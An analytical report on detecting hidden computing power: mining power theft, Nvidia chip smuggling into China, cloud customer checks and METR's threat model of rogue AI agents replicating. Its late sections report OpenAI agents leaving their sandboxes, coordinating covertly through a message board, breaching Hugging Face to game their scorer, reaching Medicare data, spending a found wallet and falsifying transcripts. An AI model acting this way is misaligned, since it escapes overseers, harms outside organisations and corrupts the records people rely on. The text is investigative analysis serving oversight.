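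A miner who bypasses the meter avoids the usual billing record, but the utility can still compare the electricity passing through a neighbourhood transformer with the total on its customers' meters. If the transformer supplies far more than the meters record, somebody is probably stealing. Free Malaysia Today's *5,133 kes curi elektrik sejak 2021, kerugian cecah RM41 juta* (2026) lists transformer meters, 5.56 million smart meters, drones and handheld heat sensors among the tools used against theft. *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* (Eng, 2025) reports that the utility also keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants.

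It is unclear how much of the mining the meters have detected. Free Malaysia Today's report, which addresses detection by these meters, gives 5,133 cases with losses of only 41 million ringgit, less than 1% of the losses from mining. The two totals may measure different things, or other methods may have found most of the large thefts.

In July 2026, police in the state of Johor raided three houses and a shop-house after gathering intelligence with the utility. They seized 71 machines that had been running for about a month, according to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026). If each machine drew 3.3 kilowatts, a reasonable figure for recent models, each building used just under 60 kilowatts on average. It would take about 36,000 such buildings to use 2,100 MW.

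The police arrested a suspected manager and two technicians, who earned around 5,000 ringgit a month from an operation making up to 100,000. Within about a month, the police had identified these hired staff but apparently not the owners, and they were still looking for the people behind the rental arrangements.

Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids nationwide between 2022 and May 2026 and arrested 629 people, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). They seized an average of about 25 machines per raid, and at most about one raid in five led to an arrest. Electricity theft continues, and a deputy minister put the losses at 700 million ringgit a year in Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026), compared with an average of about 800 million over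 the earlier period.

A Chinese miner who pays for electricity can be harder to detect than one who steals it. Malaysia's utility had a strong reason to look for miners because it was losing money to theft. When a miner pays, the power supplied through the transformer matches the power recorded by the meters, and the power company has less reason to look because it earns more the longer the mine runs.

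### Many small sites or one large one

Suppose there are 2,000 mines of 1 MW each, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding any given mine each year. In the first year they will find about 200 and leave about 1,800 running, and the chance that they find none is practically zero. Splitting a load among many sites therefore protects most of the capacity but makes it almost certain that someone discovers part of it.

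It hardly matters to miners that the world knows underground mining exists. An actor whose whole plan depends on secrecy has more to lose from the first discovery, particularly if one site leads investigators to the others. In Johor, for example, the suspected manager looked after all four buildings.

China's miners also had many separate owners. The 2,100 MW is their combined total, and nothing in the Cambridge data suggests that one organisation controlled even a tenth of it. A single owner of 2,000 sites would need common staff, suppliers and bank accounts, which investigators could use to connect the sites. The case is strong evidence that a large activity can continue despite a ban, but much weaker evidence that one actor can secretly become that large.

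Mining is also unusually easy to spread across many sites. Each machine makes its guesses independently and exchanges only small messages with the pool, so a thousand machines can do the same work in separate houses as in one hall. In an ordinary AI training run, the chips have to exchange large amounts of data every second or so, and slow connections between houses would leave them idle. Training methods that exchange less data could loosen this requirement. Running many separate copies of a trained model is already more like mining, as long as each copy fits on the chips at one site.

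A miner can also switch off when an inspector comes or when power is short, and lose only the income from those hours. AI work often needs nearly continuous power, according to Frances (2026) in *Bitcoin News Today*. He also cites infrastructure costs of $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt for mining and $8 million to $15 million for AI. At those prices, 2,100 MW would cost about $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion for mining but $17 billion to $32 billion for AI, so AI would require far larger purchases that someone could notice.

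In one respect, however, hidden AI work would be harder to detect than hidden mining. Bitcoin miners have to send their results to a public network, which is how outsiders know the world's total mining power, and most miners report to pools that can see at least a proxy's address. An AI developer can keep its results inside the building, so observers have no public total from which to infer that computing power is missing.

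## Nvidia chips smuggled into China

Chip sales come close to giving AI a public total of computing power like Bitcoin's hashrate. AI chips come from a handful of firms, an H100 costs about $30,000, and the seller records each sale. Few customers outside AI and scientific computing could use ten thousand of them, whereas hospitals and data centers both buy electricity. An observer who knew how many chips had been made could subtract those held by known owners to find how many might be hidden.

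Public data do not yet allow this. Koopmanschap and Barten's tally left 4.5 million of 20.2 million H100e, or 22%, without a known owner. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million of those to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of known smaller companies and unidentified owners.

The tally lists chips under the company that acquired them, wherever the chips are now, so a company that quietly passes some on may still appear as their owner. This hardly matters for Google's 5 million, but it could matter for a little-known cloud company. Smuggled chips may therefore be in the traced part of the tally as well as the untraced part. Koopmanschap and Barten's upper limit of about a million H100e for the largest hidden cluster assumes that few are in the traced part.

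### How many chips smugglers have moved

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small but expected it to grow. In April 2025 the department began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. China had by then imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to around 220,000 H100s, so the new rule cut off a large legal supply. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China from April to July 2025.

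Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, comparable to what the American AI company xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

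A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI calls the first step diversion and the second resale. It makes two estimates of the total smuggled, one from evidence of diversion and one from evidence of resale.

It lists alleged diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and range from six chips attributed to a college student to about 80,000 in a case involving the server maker Supermicro. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100e and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed for 111,000, which together make up nearly 90% of the H100e total. Most of the allegations remain unproven. One of the firmer cases involves the company Hao Global, where a plea deal supports a figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

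Epoch AI then reduces the list, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumes that about 80% of what the sources report is accurate, and counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then divides the result by the detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its central assumption for this rate is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

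The following table shows how much depends on that rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true | Total after a rough discount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The middle column is 282,000 divided by the detection rate. The last column is about 150,000 H100e divided by the same rate. That 150,000 comes from adding three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the smaller cases, then multiplying the sum by 0.8. Epoch AI instead draws a random value for each uncertain number, works out the total and repeats this many times. Its result for diversion, 530,000 H100e with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, is still close to the last column, so the detection rate alone can account for almost the whole width of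 the interval.

Nobody has measured that rate. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and expects the rate to be higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat smuggler can expose his earlier deliveries. This is a reasonable way to estimate how many smuggled chips eventually appear in the statistics, but detecting those earlier deliveries comes too late to stop them.

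### Counting the sellers in China

Journalists can find evidence of resale because selling these chips is legal in China, even when exporting them there breaks American law, and sellers advertise to find customers. Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

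Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers and between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. Taking roughly the geometric mean of each range gives 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. A few very large sellers can raise the total well above that. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for those months allows for sellers of that size.

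Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of using these sellers. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market and scales up its figure to include the rest, which gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

It combines the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to diversion. An average is extreme only if both numbers are high or both are low, so the combined interval is narrower than either original. The narrower interval is justified if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But the errors may be related, because several brokers appear in both sets of evidence and both sets depend heavily on what journalists uncovered. If reporters missed a whole branch of the trade, for example, both estimates could be too low.

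The uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, which seems a little strong when its diversion estimate alone allows for as few as 180,000. Even 180,000 would be enough for 18 clusters of 10,000 H100e.

### How the other estimates compare

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) and an analysis by Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk provide the two main public estimates for comparison. These are the central figures as Epoch AI reports them:

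| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 chips (103,000 H100e) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS estimate | 216,000 chips (312,000 H100e) | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 chips (159,000 H100e) | 280,000 chips (480,000 H100e) | 663,000 H100e |

The totals for both years differ slightly from the sums of the annual figures because medians do not add up exactly.

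All three estimates have wide intervals. CNAS's runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips for 2024, and ChinaTalk's runs from 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e for both years. Each estimate's central figure falls well within the others' intervals.

That agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would provide, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about the number of sellers that year and, for the most part, about their sales. If journalists' descriptions of the market misled CNAS, the error could affect all three.

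Much of the difference in H100e comes from the mix of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about an even split between Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips and older ones, which gives an average of 1.7 H100e per chip. ChinaTalk's figures imply 1.4. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the Chinese market, which supports the higher figure. Smugglers who switch to newer chips can deliver more computing power in the same number of boxes, so customs checks that count boxes would miss part of the growth.

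### Supermicro and the company that bought too much

In March 2026, US authorities charged several people at Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, and arrested one of its executives. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for $2.5 billion of servers to go to a pass-through company, which buys goods in its own name and sends them on to someone else. The indictment calls it "Company-1". Epoch AI treats these allegations as stronger evidence than press reports but still discounts them.

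The sales left a clear record, because a manufacturer can hardly sell $2.5 billion of servers without recording it. The orders would also have looked suspicious to anyone who compared them with the buyer's premises, because Company-1, according to the indictment, had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying. But the defendants worked for the manufacturer and allegedly directed the orders, so some of the people best placed to question the purchases had a reason to keep quiet.

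Tracing the servers to China was harder. Prosecutors say most of them passed through a network of brokers after leaving Company-1. Each broker adds a buyer whose name appears on the paperwork in place of the final user's. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, eventually put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1. The hold came long before the indictment, so officials recognized the problem well before the public heard of it.

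The response apparently came too late to stop some of the shipments. Prosecutors explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. If these had the same mix of chips as the rest, they contained about 29,000 H100e, nearly enough for three clusters of 10,000. The public learned of these shipments about ten months later. The indictment also suggests that at least half of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China, which would be about 70,000 H100e or more.

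If the allegations are true, the case shows how much computing power can cross a border before anyone stops it. It is weaker evidence that one hidden user can accumulate that much, because the servers may have gone to many customers, and the orders that sellers described to journalists were mostly for hundreds or a few thousand chips.

### Megaspeed and 50,000 missing chips

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg and the New York Times describe it as the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

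The difference is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports. Bloomberg's reporters compared the imports in trade records with Nvidia's inventory of the chips in the company's data centers. Neither number would have looked odd alone, because a cloud company is expected to import a lot of chips, and finding 86,000 in its data centers would reassure an inspector who did not know how many it had bought.

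The comparison does not show where the missing chips went. Some could be in storage, on their way to a site, with a lawful buyer or in China. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that some went to China, but Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed's chief executive is under scrutiny over close ties to China, and C4ADS found a complicated ownership structure whose ultimate owners may have ties to the country. Chinese ownership would not prove that the company smuggled anything.

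The smuggling left fairly good traces, which were recorded and recognized fairly well, but attribution has stalled. US scrutiny of the company is a limited response, and officials can't recover the chips until someone locates them.

The 50,000 chips would be easier to find if one owner put them all in a single building. They are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s and would need roughly 90 to 145 MW, based on power figures for Stargate's Abilene site and for H100 servers, and a site that large is hard to hide. If the chips were divided among a hundred buyers, they would fit into buildings with ordinary air-cooled chillers.

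### Searching shipments one by one

Investigators can also build up a total from individual documents. C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the buyers obtained them through companies that lacked the usual credentials. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

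The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments contained around 440 chips, so the two searches found roughly 500 in total, or about 0.1% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. C4ADS did not attempt a complete count and included only chips explicitly named in the documents. Still, the gap shows that few of the smuggled chips are explicitly identified in public records.

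OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that US authorities secretly put location trackers into some shipments, according to two people with direct knowledge of the practice. A tracker can show where a server goes, however many shell companies handle it, which would solve much of the attribution problem. But officials use trackers only in selected shipments that they are already investigating, so someone has to suspect a shipment first.

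Large orders sometimes raise suspicion. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes William's 2,400 chips and leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the inspection apparently did not prevent the deal.

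Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that Nvidia has repeatedly said it sees no indication of large-scale diversion. Nvidia knows its customers better than outsiders do, so its statement deserves some weight. But it earns the same whether or not its chips are smuggled, and its main reasons to look for smuggling are the law and its reputation.

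The Chinese developers in that report wanted 115,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and much of the construction was in Yiwu. Outsiders could see the plans and the building work without knowing where the chips would come from, or whether the developers would ever get them. One possibility is buying used chips. As data centers replace their H100s with newer chips, they will sell the old ones, and the manufacturer's records may show only the first buyer. Tom's Hardware found no evidence that Chinese companies had tried this.

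### A government that prepares for a year

Most known smugglers are traders who want to make money. A government preparing to break an agreement might do better, because it could plan the whole diversion in advance and order its own officials not to look.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict it. Both countries would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centers that each side can inspect.

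The group estimates that China could still divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without unambiguous evidence reaching the United States. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and runs the operation competently, and that the United States competently carries out the scenario's policies.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the figure is so low because most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to the post, the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips.

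Epoch AI's central estimate puts smuggled chips at 3% of the world's computing power today, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. Both figures can be right, because smuggling has left a good deal of evidence and the project's scenario gives investigators powers they do not have now. Inspectors who could demand records from every cloud company would have noticed a discrepancy like Megaspeed's sooner. But the project's estimate depends heavily on that improvement, and a customer record identifies only the named buyer, which in the Supermicro case was allegedly a front.

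"Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard. The United States might suspect a violation, and even have a good idea of its size, without being able to prove it to other governments or to its own president. A discrepancy of 50,000 chips, for example, would raise suspicion but would not prove a violation if it had several innocent explanations.

### Whether a hidden project could keep up

The AI Futures Project argues that a secret project would be too small to win. In the branch of its scenario that includes such a project, China has hidden computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development. Open research would have about 200 times as much computing power as the secret project. The group considers computing power a key driver of progress, so it expects the secret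 project to move very slowly.

A commenter on the scenario doubted this. On his reading, open competition would have produced superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the agreement begins, while the secret project needs until about 2044. He asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when it could read the discoveries that the scenario requires researchers to publish.

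The group replied that the shortage of computing power accounts for most of the delay. It acknowledged that better algorithms could leak to the secret project, and said this is one reason its plan relies on adding chips to make progress and limits improvements in algorithms. Unlike a published idea, more chips can't be obtained by copying.

The argument depends on how progress scales with computing power. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with 1/200 as much as a larger one would need 200 years to do what the larger one does in a year. If progress grew with the square root of computing power, the smaller project would need about 14 years (√200 ≈ 14), which happens to match the commenter's dates. This is only an illustration, and the group's own model is more detailed.

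Under the square-root rule, the delay depends strongly on how much the project hides:

| Hidden computing power | Share of a world total of 200 million H100e | Time to do one year's open work |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 0.1% | 22 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 14 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 8 years |
| 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% | 6 years |

The third row uses the group's median estimate for a secret project, which doesn't account for the chance of detection. Astral Codex Ten says a project with a hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade, so the group's model must slow small projects more than this rule does. Either way, the size of the diversion matters a lot, even within the range the group considers plausible.

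The argument also assumes that no one discovers a much more efficient way to build AI. Another commenter thinks researchers probably will, and that modest hardware might then be enough. In that case, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would be far more dangerous, even with the same share of the world's computing power. The AI Futures Project mostly expects advances to keep requiring large amounts of computing power.

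A secret project would also matter more if everyone else stopped. Some commenters would prefer to destroy existing chips and the factories that make them. Someone replying from the group's side concedes that this might be as good as the group's own plan or better, but warns that 100,000 hidden chips could then give an advantage they would not give in a world with hundreds of millions. The commenter who proposed destroying the chips thinks spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding such a project.

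He also believes that most AI chips wear out after about five years of use. If that is right, a secret project that needs 14 years would have to replace its chips at least twice, drawing the new ones from a supply chain that the other side had been watching since the agreement began.

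## Rented computing and AI agents acting without permission

Cloud companies rent out computing by the hour, so an actor who needs it for only a few months doesn't have to buy chips or build a data center. The rented machines sit in a known data center, where satellite images and power records can't single them out. The chip maker's sales records list only the cloud company as the buyer. The best remaining evidence is what the cloud company knows about its customer.

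A provider of rented computing charges by use, so it meters how many machines each customer runs and for how long. It also has the name on the account, an email address and the payer's details. But it generally doesn't know what the machines are for, and when the customer is a company, it may not know who is behind the company. The provider can ask about both, but the customer can lie.

### Charles Parks and the unpaid bills

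Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two well-known cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency. He opened many accounts under different names, companies and email addresses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He told one provider that he was building an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, but he had no students.

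While the scheme was running, the providers asked Parks about suspicious data usage and his growing unpaid balances, and he deflected their questions. Prosecutors give no dates for the questions, so it is unclear how quickly the providers became suspicious. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), at some point they also gave him more computing power and let him pay later. A customer who asks for both can look much like a promising start-up.

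The police arrested Parks on April 13, 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. By then he had boasted about his "really nice crypto script" in a YouTube video. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and was sentenced in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison.

The mining earned less than a third of what the computing was worth, so Parks could profit only by not paying for it. The unpaid bills were bound to get the providers' attention eventually. As with stolen electricity in Malaysia, the supplier has much less reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, even though that customer leaves the same usage records.

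Parks's operation was also small. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on an internal review that used around 7,000 AI chips, which gives a rough current price of $3 per chip per hour. At this price, Parks's $3.5 million would rent about 200 chips for eight months. Renting 10,000 chips would cost about $263 million a year, so $3.5 million would cover less than five days.

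### Identity checks for cloud customers

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule on January 29, 2024, that would make American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify who their foreign customers are. They would also have to report when customers use their services to train large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) adds that providers would have to keep records on these accounts and certify every year that they had reviewed their checks. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compares the checks to the "Know Your Customer" rules that other industries follow.

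The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Export controls and sanctions applied to cloud providers even without the rule, but they mainly restrict who may receive a service.

Identity checks would help with attribution, because they cover the person behind an account as well as the name on it. They would have helped less with Parks, an American who held some of his accounts in the names of companies he actually ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. The providers could have known who he was and still believed his story about the students.

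The proposal has other gaps. The reporting duty applies to training, so a customer who only runs a finished model would not trigger it. The rule also doesn't seem to cover a foreign cloud company that rents out its own chips, as Megaspeed does. And a customer who splits the work among several providers can keep each of them from seeing the total.

### The argument that AI agents could grow on their own

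The customer renting computing power might be an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, such as writing software or filling in forms on websites. In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published a threat model (an account of how a particular harm could come about) for what it called rogue replication. In this scenario, agents outside human control earn money and use it to obtain computing power and run more copies of themselves.

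METR researchers thought it would be impractical for authorities to shut down hidden clusters of AI agents acting without permission. They disagreed over whether the agents would ever have more than 10,000 H100 equivalents of computing power.

The scenario starts with a model running somewhere its developer can't switch it off. This could happen if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or if the model copies them out itself. The agents then have to earn money to cover their costs, through legal online work or crime.

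A modest difference in what AI agents earn from each rented chip can determine whether they grow rapidly or die out. Suppose, for illustration, that they rent chips at $3 an hour and earn $4 an hour with each one. Each month's income then pays for a third more chips the next month, so agents that start with 64 chips reach 10,000 in about a year and a half. If they earn only $2.50 an hour, they lose a sixth of their chips every month and eventually have none left.

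The starting figure of 64 chips is a rough guess at what one copy of a very large model needs, and smaller models need fewer. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 5 terabytes of weights takes up about 63 chips, which requires eight standard servers with eight chips each.

The agents could be very hard to shut down. By the same figure, agents that own their chips could spread 10,000 H100e across about 156 sites, each drawing less than 0.1 MW and needing only ordinary air conditioning. Copies of a model can run independently, like mining machines, so the other sites would keep working if police closed one. If the sites share no accounts or suppliers, finding one may not lead investigators to another.

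### How well the premises hold up

The premise that agents can earn enough is probably the weakest at present. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in four attempts. A very large model might need 64 chips, which cost about $4,600 a day at $3 an hour each, so $5,000 would pay for roughly one day. However, one copy can work on many tasks at once.

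Four days is a short time to start a business, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But the failure fits a wider pattern. 80,000 Hours explains that agents do best when they can make many small attempts and quickly learn whether each one worked. They do much worse at open-ended work that needs judgment, and making a living involves a lot of such work.

Agents that get better at business would still compete with companies, which can run equally good models legally on far more chips and will drive down the price of any online work that agents can do. Crime has less of this competition, but its victims may complain to the police or their bank. Still, online fraud has always had victims and continues anyway.

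People also disagree about the supply of chips. Governments and chip makers could probably keep agents from getting most new chips, which go to a fairly small number of large buyers. The agents would then fall further behind as everyone else's hardware improved. Keeping them from small rentals and used equipment would be much harder, because 10,000 H100e is a small share of the world's stock. A rogue population could therefore be nearly impossible to eliminate but unable to grow very large, so people who agree that hidden clusters would survive can reasonably disagree about whether they would pass 10,000 H100e.

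Growth would also create more evidence, because a larger population of agents has more accounts, makes more payments and has more chances to make mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes, so whatever exposes one group could help investigators find the rest. More capable agents might deliberately vary their behaviour, but they would have to do it well at every site.

At 10,000 H100e, they would also need to bring in and spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Splitting the chips among 156 sites would make each building ordinary but would not reduce that sum. The money would have to pass through many accounts in the names of people or companies that can legally hold them.

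METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents inside four AI companies and concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation. However, 80,000 Hours reports that a tester at Anthropic expected the company to catch such an operation within days or at most weeks.

### What happened in 2026

The threat model was largely speculative when METR published it. Since then, without anyone asking them to, agents have broken out of their test environments, entered other organisations' systems and worked together in their hundreds, and one agent has spent someone else's money.

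The agents in the cases below ran on the computers of their developer, OpenAI, which could switch them off. They were mostly trying to complete tasks that OpenAI had set them, and they were not accumulating money or computing power. These were not cases of rogue replication, so they provide little evidence about how fast uncontrolled agents could grow. They do provide evidence about whether anybody recognizes unauthorized activity and traces it to the right actor.

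The earliest sign came on May 12, when an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note asking for it in an internal software store that other agents also used. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that around May 26 an internal team noticed this activity and some forbidden internet access.

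On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Within a day or so, staff had correctly linked it to agents in a cybersecurity test and seen that the agents were using the software store as a message board. But the staff failed to respond properly, advising that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents kept going until the store stopped working under the load late on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that agents had gained administrator access, and blocked the routes they had used. But incident-response leaders did not yet understand the message board's significance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

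From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the wider episode, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked so that they could fool it.

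Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. Its monitoring system uses AI to pick out real warnings from the daily noise, and a combination of these warnings revealed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, correctly says that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model the agents used or whose they were.

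OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and that its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing their evidence.

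Attributing the attack took nine days from its start, but almost ten weeks from the first note on the message board. These dates rest mostly on OpenAI's own account, since METR did not examine how the company detected the incident. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators rely on those transcripts to learn what agents did, so more extensive tampering would be a serious problem.

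### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

The Hugging Face case was discovered more quickly than an earlier one in Australia. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

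OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It waited to tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until September 10, when it wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19, three months after the breach.

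Services Australia had not found the breach on its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have been discovered without the company's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI came across the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, which someone had noticed.

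OpenAI later disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company classed two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In another incident, on June 26, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something its task required. OpenAI identified this only in September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). The agent had considered whether it had permission and decided that it could use the wallet because the access details were public. It did not try to save any of the money, but the case shows that an agent can obtain funds without earning them.

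| Activity | When it happened | When someone recognized it | When someone traced it to OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board inside OpenAI | From May 12 | Around May 26 | Around May 26 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | By August 12 |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | September |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13 | By July 16 | July 20 |

Detection may have improved since the summer. Kwon told the hearing in October that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One quick warning is encouraging, but it does not show how many incidents the new alarms miss.

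OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It had switched some safeguards off to measure what the models could do. If OpenAI is right, the summer's delays make detection look harder than it would be for an ordinary customer's agents. But someone running a stolen model could also leave the safeguards off.

Agents outside a developer's control would also leave much less detailed records. OpenAI could discover a June breach in August because it had stored records of what its agents did. Its review covers around 50 petabytes of data, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A cloud provider that unknowingly rents machines to an agent has only usage records, a name and a payment history. Victims might notice and report an intrusion themselves, as Hugging Face did, but Services Australia learned of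 its intruder from an email.

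## Hidden money: Danske Bank's Estonian branch and Archegos

A company, government or population of AI agents that needs hundreds of millions of dollars for chips would normally have to move the money through banks. Banks already check customers' identities, much as the US Commerce Department has proposed that cloud companies do, and they must report customers who look suspicious. So bank records should be a good place to notice a large accumulation.

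In two well-documented cases, banks recorded far larger sums but missed key facts about them. Customers of Danske Bank's Estonian branch hid who owned their money. Archegos, an American investment firm, dealt with its banks under its own name but hid the total size of its bets on stocks.

### What banks report and who reads it

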